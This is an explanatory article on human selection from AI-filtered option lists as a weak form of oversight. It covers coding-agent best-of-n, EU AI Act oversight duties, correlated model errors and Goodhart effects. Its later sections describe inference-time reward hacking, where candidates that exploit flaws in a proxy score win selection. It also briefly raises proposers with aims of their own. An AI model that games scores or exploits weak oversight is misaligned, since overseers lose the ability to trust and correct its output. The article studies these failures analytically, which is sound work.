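# Human choice from optimizer-filtered options as a weak form of oversight

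## What it means to choose from a filtered list

Many AI systems produce far more than anyone will read. For example, a language model may write dozens of answers to one question, after which software discards most of them and a person picks from the rest. The options can also be plans, pieces of code, prompts or whole trained models. Because a person makes the final decision, this arrangement is a form of human oversight, a way for people to keep control of what an AI system does. How much control the person has depends largely on how the options were generated and filtered.

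Choosing from a filtered list predates language models. It appears in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-step scale of automation, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarizes. The computer offers no help at the bottom of the scale, acts on its own at the top, and "narrows the selection down to a few" on the third step. Many systems stop at that step. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covered 36 papers on software that helps people explore data through charts, and in 20 of them the software offered a few options instead of the whole set. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* calls the 1978 scale "mind-limiting" and one-dimensional. That criticism seems fair for filtered lists, because the scale puts a program that cuts five options to three on the same step as one that cuts a million to three.

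### From possibilities to outcome

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that dates some invoices a day late. The chain starts with a space of possibilities, here every possible edit to the program. Most would break something, some would fix the bug, and a few would fix it in a way the programmer would still be happy with a year later.

The *generator* is the process that produces candidates from this space. The assistant runs a language model 64 times on the same request, and the solutions differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. This step narrows the options a lot before anything is scored, because a fix that the model would almost never write has almost no chance of appearing, however good it is.

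The *filter* then scores the candidates and selects which ones the person sees. In the example, it runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should, and 20 of the 64 solutions pass. It ranks those 20 by a *proxy score* and keeps the top three. The proxy score stands in for *true value*, which is how good a candidate is by the standard the programmer would endorse if fully informed. A candidate's score can differ from its true value, and selecting strongly for high scores tends to widen the gap. This is called the Goodhart effect. If the assistant kept only the top-scoring solution out of the n it drew, the method would be *best-of-n*, with n equal to 64, and the programmer would have no options to choose between.

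Working coding agents filter in much this way. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, many of them run tests first, then either hold a vote or ask a language model to judge the remaining solutions. To hold a vote, the software groups equivalent solutions and puts forward one from the largest group. A system called Agentless standardizes the formatting first, so that trivial variants do not count as separate solutions. The survey criticizes voting because it ignores what a solution contains and favors whatever the underlying model leans towards. A judging model reads the content but has its own limits. Solutions that pass every test can still behave differently from the developers' own fix, because the tests check only part of what the code does. *EGSS* (2026) addresses this problem by building a broader set of tests out of several attempts.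 It keeps the solutions whose pass rate clears a threshold and has several selectors vote on those.

A filter can also discard candidates for reasons unrelated to quality. The system in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) wrote bug fixes, some with an accompanying test. Its original selector grouped matching solutions and favored the largest group. Test code varies more between attempts than the fix does, so solutions with tests fell into small groups and were not selected. The designers wanted the tests, so they built a new selector that groups solutions by the fix alone and then prefers those that include a test. In production, the system also selects nothing when no valid fix is available, which is useful because a short list of bad solutions can look much like a short list of good ones.

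The options that survive the filter form the *menu*, the short list of k candidates that a person sees. In the example, k is three. The menu's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the right option. Coverage limits how often the person can choose correctly, because even a careful person cannot find a good fix among three bad ones.

The three solutions must then be displayed in some order and at some length, perhaps with a label such as "recommended". In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) points out that even two versions of a program may be too much for a person to judge, given the time it takes to read and run them, and that an interface may use another model to process the material first. One interface Shi describes uses a language model to break two answers into separate claims and link related ones, with a button that brings back the original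 text. This may well help people compare the answers, but it adds another automated step between the candidates and the person.

The *chooser*, the person who picks from the menu, might take the second solution, for example, or none of them. The programmer may then merge the pick into the product straight away, edit it, or use it as the starting point for 64 more attempts. A programmer could see identical menus when fixing a throwaway script and a hospital's billing system, but a bad pick does far more harm in the billing system.

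### Outputs, models and prompts

The most familiar form is picking among several outputs for the same task. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, offers this through a command called /best-of-n. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes how the command sends one task to several models, each working in its own isolated copy of the project, and nothing enters the main copy until the user picks a winner and applies it. Cursor 3, available by April 2026, added a "parent agent" that comments on the results. An earlier release, described in *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*, already evaluated all parallel runs and recommended one, with a comment explaining why. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a similar best-of-N setting for its coding agent, Codex, which allows one to four attempts. These products use the name more loosely than the definition above.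 When a user compares three or four attempts, the software ranks or comments on them but discards almost nothing. The cut from 64 to three discards far more, though it could look the same on the screen.

People also choose among trained models. During training, a developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at different stages, and may also train several variants before deciding which version to release. Customers then choose among the released models. At one point in 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* offered Plus subscribers a short list that included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. People compare such models using summaries like the one that Epoch AI, a research group, publishes for a coding benchmark named CursorBench. It gives a correctness score for most models at each level of reasoning effort, and the accompanying data includes the cost per task. Choosing a model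 affects more than choosing a single output, because the chosen model produces all the later answers. The choice also depends more on the proxy score, because nobody can read a model line by line as a programmer can read a fix.

Some menus consist of prompts or suggested text. Chatbots often show example requests, which help people learn what the system can do, as Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) note in *Interactive AI Alignment*. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat Microsoft Copilot as typical of assistants that stay in the background until the user wants them. In their example, the assistant suggests queries when a user researching the economic impact of AI opens a search engine, and suggests completions when the user later opens a code editor. Suggested queries appear at the very start of the work, where they influence which question the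 user asks. But the user can easily ignore such a menu and keep typing.

### Approving, writing and rating

Choosing from a menu differs from approving or vetoing a single proposal. Codex, for example, has a setting that controls when it pauses for human approval before running a command, and the person then allows or blocks that one command. The 1978 scale distinguishes a computer that acts once the human approves from one that acts unless the human objects within a time limit, so only the second acts if the human doesn't respond. A menu also lets the person compare options. With three fixes side by side, the programmer can see that there was more than one way to repair the invoices, and the differences between the fixes are often what the programmer most needs to decide about. But a menu with no way to say "none of these" is in one respect weaker than a veto, because the programmer cannot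 reject all the fixes.

Writing the options oneself gives more control than either, because an author can include something the generator would never have produced. Terry and colleagues describe how AI moves people away from this role. In older software, users carry out specific operations, such as deleting a word or drawing a line, while with AI they describe the outcome they want and the system produces it. Some arrangements fall between choosing and writing. In the scheme that Feng and colleagues propose, a "collaborator" can edit the agent's plan directly, adding and deleting steps, while a "consultant" can ask for changes but may be unable to make them. Cursor lets users ask for a solution that combines parts of different ones, which gives them back some of an author's control.

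Rating looks the most like choosing. For InstructGPT, the model behind the original ChatGPT, OpenAI showed annotators between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked them to rank them all, as Shi recounts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, and OpenAI trained on all of them. It used the rankings to change the model that would write later responses, not to pick a response for immediate use. A rater's judgement therefore has a small effect on many future outputs, combined with the judgements of other raters, while a chooser's judgement directly decides one outcome. If a company logs its users' picks and trains on them, each pick both decides an outcome and influences later outputs.

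### Oversight, but weak

Choosing from a filtered list can be called oversight because a person makes the decision and can refuse every option. If all three invoice fixes would delete customer records, and the programmer notices, the programmer can reject them all and prevent the deletion.

Choosing from a filtered list is a weak form of oversight because the person sees only the options that passed the filter. In the example, 61 of the 64 solutions never reached the programmer, and 17 of those had passed the tests. If the best fix was one of the 17, the programmer has no way of knowing. Rejecting all three options shown does not recover that fix either, because a second request goes through the same generator and filter.

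The three solutions the programmer does see are also hard to judge. Terry and colleagues point out that the correctness of arbitrary code is undecidable, meaning no general procedure can settle it for every program. They also mention that users of generative systems sometimes feel overwhelmed by the volume of output. That is why there is a filter. The programmer could be shown all 64 solutions, but hardly anyone would read them.

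Schneier's 2023 essay *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* uses the restaurant menu to describe the loss. Diners have detailed preferences and kitchens could cook a great many things, but diners choose from a list of only a few dozen dishes. Schneier hopes that AI will widen this bottleneck, for instance by offering each diner "a personalized list of choices". Such a list would probably suit the diner better than the printed one, but something other than the diner would still have drawn it up, and the diner might be less likely to wonder what was left off.

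The filter discussed so far is merely imperfect. It is harder to judge whether a person's final say is enough when the system making the proposals might have aims of its own. People working on AI safety argued over this in 2012 while debating AIs that only propose plans.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields where a stand-alone system can count as high-risk. A system that reads 400 job applications and shows a recruiter five of them is much more likely to qualify than an ordinary coding assistant, which falls outside these fields.

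The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
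- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, through a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The recruiter clearly has the power to reject all five names, but nothing in the list above mentions the other 395 applicants, whom the system considered and dropped. The article refers to the system's "output", which on a narrow reading means only the five names. A more generous reading would also cover the dropped applicants, because a recruiter who properly understands the system's limitations would have to know what it ranks on and what sort of applicant it tends to miss, and a recruiter who may decide not to use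 the system can go back to the whole pile, if there is time.

It is also not obvious who has to make sure of this. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers, the companies that develop a system, and deployers, the organizations that use it. This division matters a lot for a filtered list, because the provider builds the filter but the recruiter's employer decides whether the recruiter gets ten minutes for the five names or a day for the whole pile.

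These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

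## How much a single pick can steer the outcome

One way to compare the filter's influence with the chooser's is to count how far each of them narrows the possibilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a unit for this in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure needs a ranking of all possible outcomes from best to worst. Take the outcome that actually happened and count how many outcomes rank at least as high. Then:

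bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top half of the ranking scores one bit, an outcome in the top quarter scores two, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

### Filter and chooser in bits

The same arithmetic works however many options the filter removes. Suppose a system generates a million candidates and shows a person four. The filter makes the set 250,000 times smaller, which is log₂(250,000), or about 17.9 bits of selection. The person's pick makes it four times smaller again and adds 2 bits, about a tenth of the total. In the invoice example, narrowing 64 fixes to three provides 4.4 bits and the programmer's pick adds 1.6, more than a quarter of the total.

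A pick from four options carries at most two bits, and it carries that much only if the chooser was equally likely to pick any of them. If the chooser takes the top option 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the pick carries about 0.85 bits on average, because anyone who knew the ranking could usually have predicted it.

Adding an option to reject all four gives the chooser five possible responses instead of four, which raises the maximum from 2 bits to about 2.3 (log₂ 5). If each rejection brings up a new menu, someone who rejects three menus and picks from the fourth has selected one option out of 16, which is 4 bits. But each extra bit doubles the number of options the chooser has to read, so matching the filter's 17.9 bits this way would mean reading about 250,000 options.

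The totals depend on where the count starts. Yudkowsky measures improbability against what would happen with no optimization, and a language model's drafts are already very far from random text, so a count that starts at the million candidates leaves out everything the generator did. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and one commenter objected that the number mostly reflects the size of the problem space and ignores how many trials the search took. These are good reasons to distrust any absolute total, but they matter less for comparing the filter with the chooser, since both act on the same million candidates.

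### Bits are not value

The essay also shows by example that the number of bits in a choice is a poor measure of its importance. A single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit, while picking a typeface out of 250,000 takes 17.9 bits.

A chooser's two bits of selection can matter more than a filter's 17.9 if the filter selected for different qualities. Suppose the filter selects invoice fixes for speed and brevity, and two of the four survivors delete customer records. A programmer who notices can rule out both with one bit, which matters more than anything else in the process. The option to reject all four adds only 0.3 bits, but it may be the only choice that prevents a disaster.

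How much a pick can steer the outcome depends on whether the chooser can see the difference between the options. Suppose each option on a menu of four has a 30% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, all four options are flawed in 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of menus. If the options share the flaw, perhaps because the generator misread the request the same way each time, all four are flawed in 30% of menus.

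| | Independent flaws | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser cannot see the flaw | flawed pick 30% of the time | flawed pick 30% of the time |
| Chooser sees it but must pick one | flawed pick 0.8% of the time | flawed pick 30% of the time |
| Chooser sees it and can reject all four | no flawed picks, 0.8% of menus rejected | no flawed picks, 30% of menus rejected |

A chooser who can't see the flaw gets a flawed option 30% of the time, whether the options are independent or share the flaw. They still exercise two full bits of selection, but on other features, so they avoid the flaw no better than if they picked at random. A chooser who can see the flaw benefits greatly from a menu of independent options, but a menu whose options share the flaw doesn't help unless the chooser can reject them all.

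Real cases presumably fall in between. If half of the 30% risk comes from a common cause and the rest is independent, all four options are flawed in about 15% of menus, and nearly all of those menus result from the common cause. The example also treats the 30% as fixed, but a filter can raise it by favoring flawed candidates. Experiments discussed later address how often people miss flaws.

### Why four options can amount to two

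If two of four options are near-copies, the chooser effectively has three. The effective number of options is the number of fully distinct options that would offer the same variety. It is often well below the number shown, because a generator run many times on the same request tends to produce similar outputs.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the answers were. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to write a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from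 the Qwen family gave identical answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. They compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas and found that the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect survived.

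They also counted ideas directly. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The effective number of metaphors, which they computed from how evenly the answers were spread across metaphors, was 6.2. But 132 of the answers listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Among the rest, the river's share was 85% and the effective number fell to 1.86. That is about 0.9 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally common metaphors. A random draw of four of these single-metaphor answers would contain only rivers about half the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so most menus should be more varied than this.

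Neither study compared the models with people, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) did, using 390 prompts in 13 languages. About three volunteers had already answered each prompt. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, two answers from different models 0.750, and two answers from different people 0.657. Basque was the only language in which people resembled each other more than different models did. These results seem to establish that the effect is real, at least for the 23 open-weight models tested, though it is smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested.

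The repetition can also be hard to spot. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures. On each measure, 0 means that answers from different models were as far apart as random pairs, and 1 means that they were as close as two answers from the same model. The score was 0.905 for overall meaning, 0.341 for overlap in wording, and 0.115 for the way answers open. Models say similar things in different words, so four answers from four models may look like a wider choice than they are. From 2024 to 2026, on most of the measures that changed, each model's answers became more like one another but less like those of other models. That makes repeated runs of one model a worse source of options than before, and a mix of models a relatively better one.

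### Shared mistakes

Similar answers are a bigger problem because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

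A simple formula converts shared errors into an effective number. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study that used AI judges to check product labels, gives it as

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full, and if ρ is 1, they all count as one. The study had 21 judges with a ρ of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6. Adding more would hardly have helped, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, here 2.8. Four options whose flaws were correlated to the same degree would be worth 1.9.

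Studies of other panels found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 were worth about two. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, a measured case of the problem in the shared-flaw example. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item in the whole test. These models were grading and classifying, not writing options for a menu, but each verdict is in effect a candidate answer, and there is little reason to expect mistakes in longer answers to be independent.

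### What more variety recovers

Changing how a model picks its words seems to restore little variety. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p probably does not increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods, and they instead tried rewording the prompts, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. The answers varied more by several measures, but the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

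Letting the model see its earlier answers works better. In Zhang, Diddee and colleagues' *NoveltyBench* (2025), models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave fewer than three distinct answers in ten independent attempts. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, three leading models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. In verbalized sampling, a related method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for a list of answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and software then draws from that list. So a system that runs a model 64 separate times may well produce less variety than one that asks for a list. But most of this evidence comes from creative and open-ended requests, and the results could differ for bug fixes.

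Using several generators helps, but how much varies a lot with the task. In Davey and colleagues' figures, switching models closes about half of the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers. The gain was smaller for scientific hypotheses. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier models to propose hypotheses that extended published papers. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of a single model raised the effective number of hypotheses from 2.9 to 3.6 for materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 for biology.

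Pooling can even make the menu worse, because the second generator may be weaker than the first. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored sets of 50 answers on how many distinct, good answers they contained, relative to the best possible set. Splitting the 50 between the two best models raised the score from 23.8% to 25.6% on one collection of questions, but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on another. Using the best model for each question would have scored 33.0% and 59.6%, but that requires knowing in advance which model is best. A program they trained to predict this scored 26.3% on the first collection.

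Combining the strongest models does not always give the best result. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that replacing one or two of a panel's most accurate judges with weaker ones could improve both the panel's accuracy and its effective number of judges, because the strong judges had been duplicating each other.

A second filter may also exclude the good options that the first one dropped. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of that gap is appropriate, because some applicants don't fit the job. But a recruiter who suspects that a system has dropped good applicants can't assume that a competitor's system would select them.

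Choosing among models' answers can still help when their failures only partly overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which studies the old engineering idea of running several versions of a program side by side, points out that correlated failures rule out the ideal case but don't make the extra versions useless. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and a majority vote on 84.3%. Such high coverage is easier to reach when there are only a few possible answers, but a lawyer who could recognize the right answer in a menu of all the models' answers would still have beaten every model and the vote.

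### Picks that add up

A pick steers the outcome much more when it determines which options come next. Ten rounds of four options allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, different paths, so the ten picks together can provide up to 20 bits of selection.

Interactive evolution works this way. Richard Dawkins popularized it in 1986 with *The Blind Watchmaker*, a book on natural selection, and a program that drew stick figures called biomorphs. Nine numbers, which served as genes, determined each figure. The program displayed a parent's offspring, each with a small random change, and the user picked one to be the next parent. Dawkins had expected only tree-like shapes, but he was soon breeding figures that looked like insects. Picbreeder, a website from 2007, did the same with pictures. It showed 15 at a time, so one pick carried up to 3.9 bits of information, and users could continue from pictures that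 others had published. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, bred a picture of a car from one of an alien face.

The user has unusual control here because the changes are random, so no filter pushes the result in another direction, and because the offspring resemble their parent, so later rounds preserve what earlier picks achieved. An AI system that offers menus may lack one or both of these properties. If a filter cuts a million candidates to four in every round, ten rounds give the chooser 20 bits and the filter 179, so the chooser's share is still a tenth. If the options are as alike as the metaphors for time, the chooser's 20 bits fall to about 9. The user also cannot simply decide on a destination. Stanley was not looking for a car, and he could reach one only because somebody found each picture along the way appealing enough to keep.

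In practice, fatigue from comparing options limits how many rounds of picks one person can make. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey of interactive evolution put the limit at around 10 to 20 rounds. Picbreeder got around this partly by letting one user start where another had stopped.

### Teaching a model to choose

Another way around fatigue is to train a model on people's judgements and let it do the choosing. This is also a common reply to the whole argument from bits. Suppose only one plan in ten billion is good. Finding it takes about 33 bits, and no person could read that many plans. But a model that has learned what people approve of could score them all, so on this view the shortage of human bits is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. People can also teach such a model faster than they can steer by picking, because ranking nine answers, as some of InstructGPT's annotators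 did, conveys up to 18.5 bits, while naming the best one conveys at most 3.2.

The reply works only if the judgements contain the relevant information. A model that learns from people who can't see the hidden flaw can't learn about it from them. It can keep choosing without fatigue, but it will still get a flawed option 30% of the time.

It also assumes that people can recognize progress before they have seen success. Suppose that one plan in a hundred million is good and that judging a plan takes ten hours. Someone who picked plans at random to judge would need about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to find a good one. Comparisons help enormously when some failures are visibly closer to success than others. A person who watches a simulated robot attempt a backflip can say which of two failed attempts was better, and a model can learn from that judgment. Comparisons don't help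 with guessing a password, because a near miss looks the same as any other failure. Plans for complicated real-world problems probably lie between the two, and people who find the reply convincing tend to place them nearer the backflip.

The learned model also makes mistakes. If it wrongly approves one bad plan in a million, and one plan in ten billion is good, about 10,000 bad plans pass for every good one. A second check with the same error rate would cut this to one bad plan for every hundred good ones if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If it repeated a tenth of the first check's mistakes, about 1,000 bad plans would still pass for every good one. The panels of AI judges suggest that such overlap is normal. And once a model has learned to imitate the chooser, its approval is itself a proxy score, and a search through ten billion plans would select very strongly for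 it.

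## How filtering by an imperfect score changes what reaches the menu

A filter returns the candidates with the highest proxy scores, which are not typical of the pool. A candidate can score very highly either because it is very good or because the score greatly overestimates its quality. How many of each kind reach the menu depends on how many candidates the filter searches and what kinds of errors the score has.

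### How far best-of-n moves the output

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest scorer of n independent draws from one model, is the easiest filter to analyze. The winners differ from the model's ordinary output, and researchers usually measure the difference by the KL divergence, which averages (on a logarithmic scale) how much more likely the method makes the outputs it returns. The standard formula is

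KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. To derive it, rank everything the model could write by proxy score, and let u be the winner's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. All n candidates fall below a given u with probability uⁿ. An output at position u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to come out of best-of-n as out of a single draw. The logarithm of that ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and since ln u averages −1/n for the winner, the formula follows.

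For n = 16, the formula gives a divergence of about 1.84 nats, or 2.6 bits. This is less than the 4 bits that cutting 16 candidates to one would suggest, because about 36% of the time none of the 16 is in the best sixteenth of the model's possible outputs. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching 3.2 nats for 64 candidates and only 10 for 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most make the good output certain, a divergence of 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that the model rarely repeats itself within n draws, but it overstates the amount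 of selection when the model is repetitive.

The same paper shows that the winner outscores a fresh draw from the model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16, because the fresh draw is as likely as any of the other 16 to be the best of the 17. These are proxy scores, so the 94% does not measure how often the winner has the higher true value.

### The winner's curse

In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies this idea, called the winner's curse, to best-of-n. The highest-scoring of n candidates is likely to be one that the score overrates, even if the score is right on average.

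The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that

score = true value + error

where value and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner's score is about 3.5.

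True value and error contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's 3.5, or about 1.8. A filter that ranked by true value would have found a candidate worth 2.5.

The general rule, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is that the expected value behind a score is

score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

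when both have a mean of 0. If the error has four times the variance of the value, only a fifth of the winner's score is real. The best of 100 then scores 5.6 and is worth 1.1.

Someone who knows the two variances can shrink every score accordingly and stop being disappointed. But shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so the same candidates reach the menu.

This is the mildest kind of Goodhart effect. In the equal-variance example, raising n from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the winner's true value from 1.8 to 2.7, so the extra candidates still help. As Gao and colleagues point out, normally distributed noise alone can never make true value fall as the score rises.

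### Why the menu misrepresents the pool

Filtering also changes how the candidates' qualities relate to one another. Suppose the score favors confident answers whether or not they are correct, and confidence and correctness are unrelated in the pool. On the menu, hesitant answers will tend to be better than confident ones, because a hesitant answer must be very good to score high enough, while a confident one may have been selected for its style.

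In the equal-variance example, value and error are uncorrelated across the pool. Their correlation is −0.76 among the top 5% of scores and −0.82 among the top 1%. In nearly every menu, the more confidently written answers therefore tend to be worse, even though the generator's output as a whole has no such pattern. Someone who saw only menus might wrongly conclude that confident writing makes answers worse.

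The score also becomes much less useful for comparing the candidates that pass the filter. Its correlation with true value is 0.71 across the whole pool but only 0.35 within the top 5%, because filtering removes most of the variation in the score but leaves much of the variation in value. A filter's accuracy on unselected outputs therefore overstates how reliably it ranks the options on the menu.

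### Errors large enough to swamp the value

Scores can go wrong in worse ways than evenly spread noise. Keep the same example, but suppose that one candidate in 1,000 happens to trigger a bug in the scoring program that adds ten points, however good or bad the candidate is. If any such candidate is in the pool, it will almost certainly win. The winner's average true value is then roughly as follows:

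| Candidates drawn | Without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The bug hardly matters with ten candidates, because they rarely include one that triggers it. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and the winner's true value is lower than with ten. True value recovers a little by 10,000 candidates only because about ten of them trigger the bug, and the best of those ten is fairly good.

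That recovery would not last if there were also rarer bugs that added 100 points, and even rarer ones that added 1,000. Heavy-tailed errors behave roughly like this. Their extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, whereas those of a normal distribution become rare very quickly. Suppose one error in 100 exceeds 10 points, one in 10,000 exceeds 100, and the pattern continues. A candidate that scores 10 then has an expected true value of about 0.3, and one that scores 100 has an expected true value of about 0.03. No candidate is good enough to score 100 on merit, so a score of 100 indicates a huge error and gives almost no information about the candidate's true value.

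Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two general results for a filter that passes everything above a cut-off, both assuming that value and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and value has a sufficiently thinner tail, raising the cut-off eventually brings the average true value of what passes back to that of the unfiltered pool. If the error is light-tailed and value has no upper limit, raising the cut-off increases average true value without limit. Drawing more candidates raises the score needed to win, so it acts much like raising the cut-off.

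Some evidence on which case real filters resemble comes from Kwa and colleagues, who examined two small reward models, which are language models trained to predict which answers people prefer. One of them scored 16,000 texts by an ordinary chat model, and the scores looked close to normally distributed. The researchers also searched for texts with extreme scores. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above average and was so improbable that no realistic number of draws would produce it. This is decent evidence against heavy tails, at least for those models.

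It is much weaker evidence that filtering is safe, because the reassuring theorem also assumes that value and error are independent. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. Exploiting a flaw in the score often makes an answer worse, for example by padding it with whatever raises the score.

### How true value rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its score counted as true value. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used them as filters. As n grew, true value first rose and then fell, along the curve

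gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

with α and β fitted to each filter. They settled on this curve using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger filters and filters trained on more comparisons did better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were hardly better than chance.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where KL is four times as large. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain falls very gradually past the peak. If the peak came at about 150 candidates, a filter that searched 1,500 would still keep 93% of the best gain, and the gain would not vanish until about 24 million. This evidence suggests that searching somewhat too many candidates loses little of the gain.

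Newer results show that the fall can be far steeper. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer each question up to 512 times and used a reward model to pick an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Here true value was measured by whether the answer was correct, not by a second reward model used in place of human judgment. The comparison suggests that Gao and colleagues' setup produced a milder fall, perhaps because the filter and the "true" score were models of the same type.

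Khalaf and colleagues tried to explain the shape mathematically. They call the n at which true value peaks the *hacking threshold*. Beyond it, the proxy score keeps rising while true value falls. According to their theorem, true value under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

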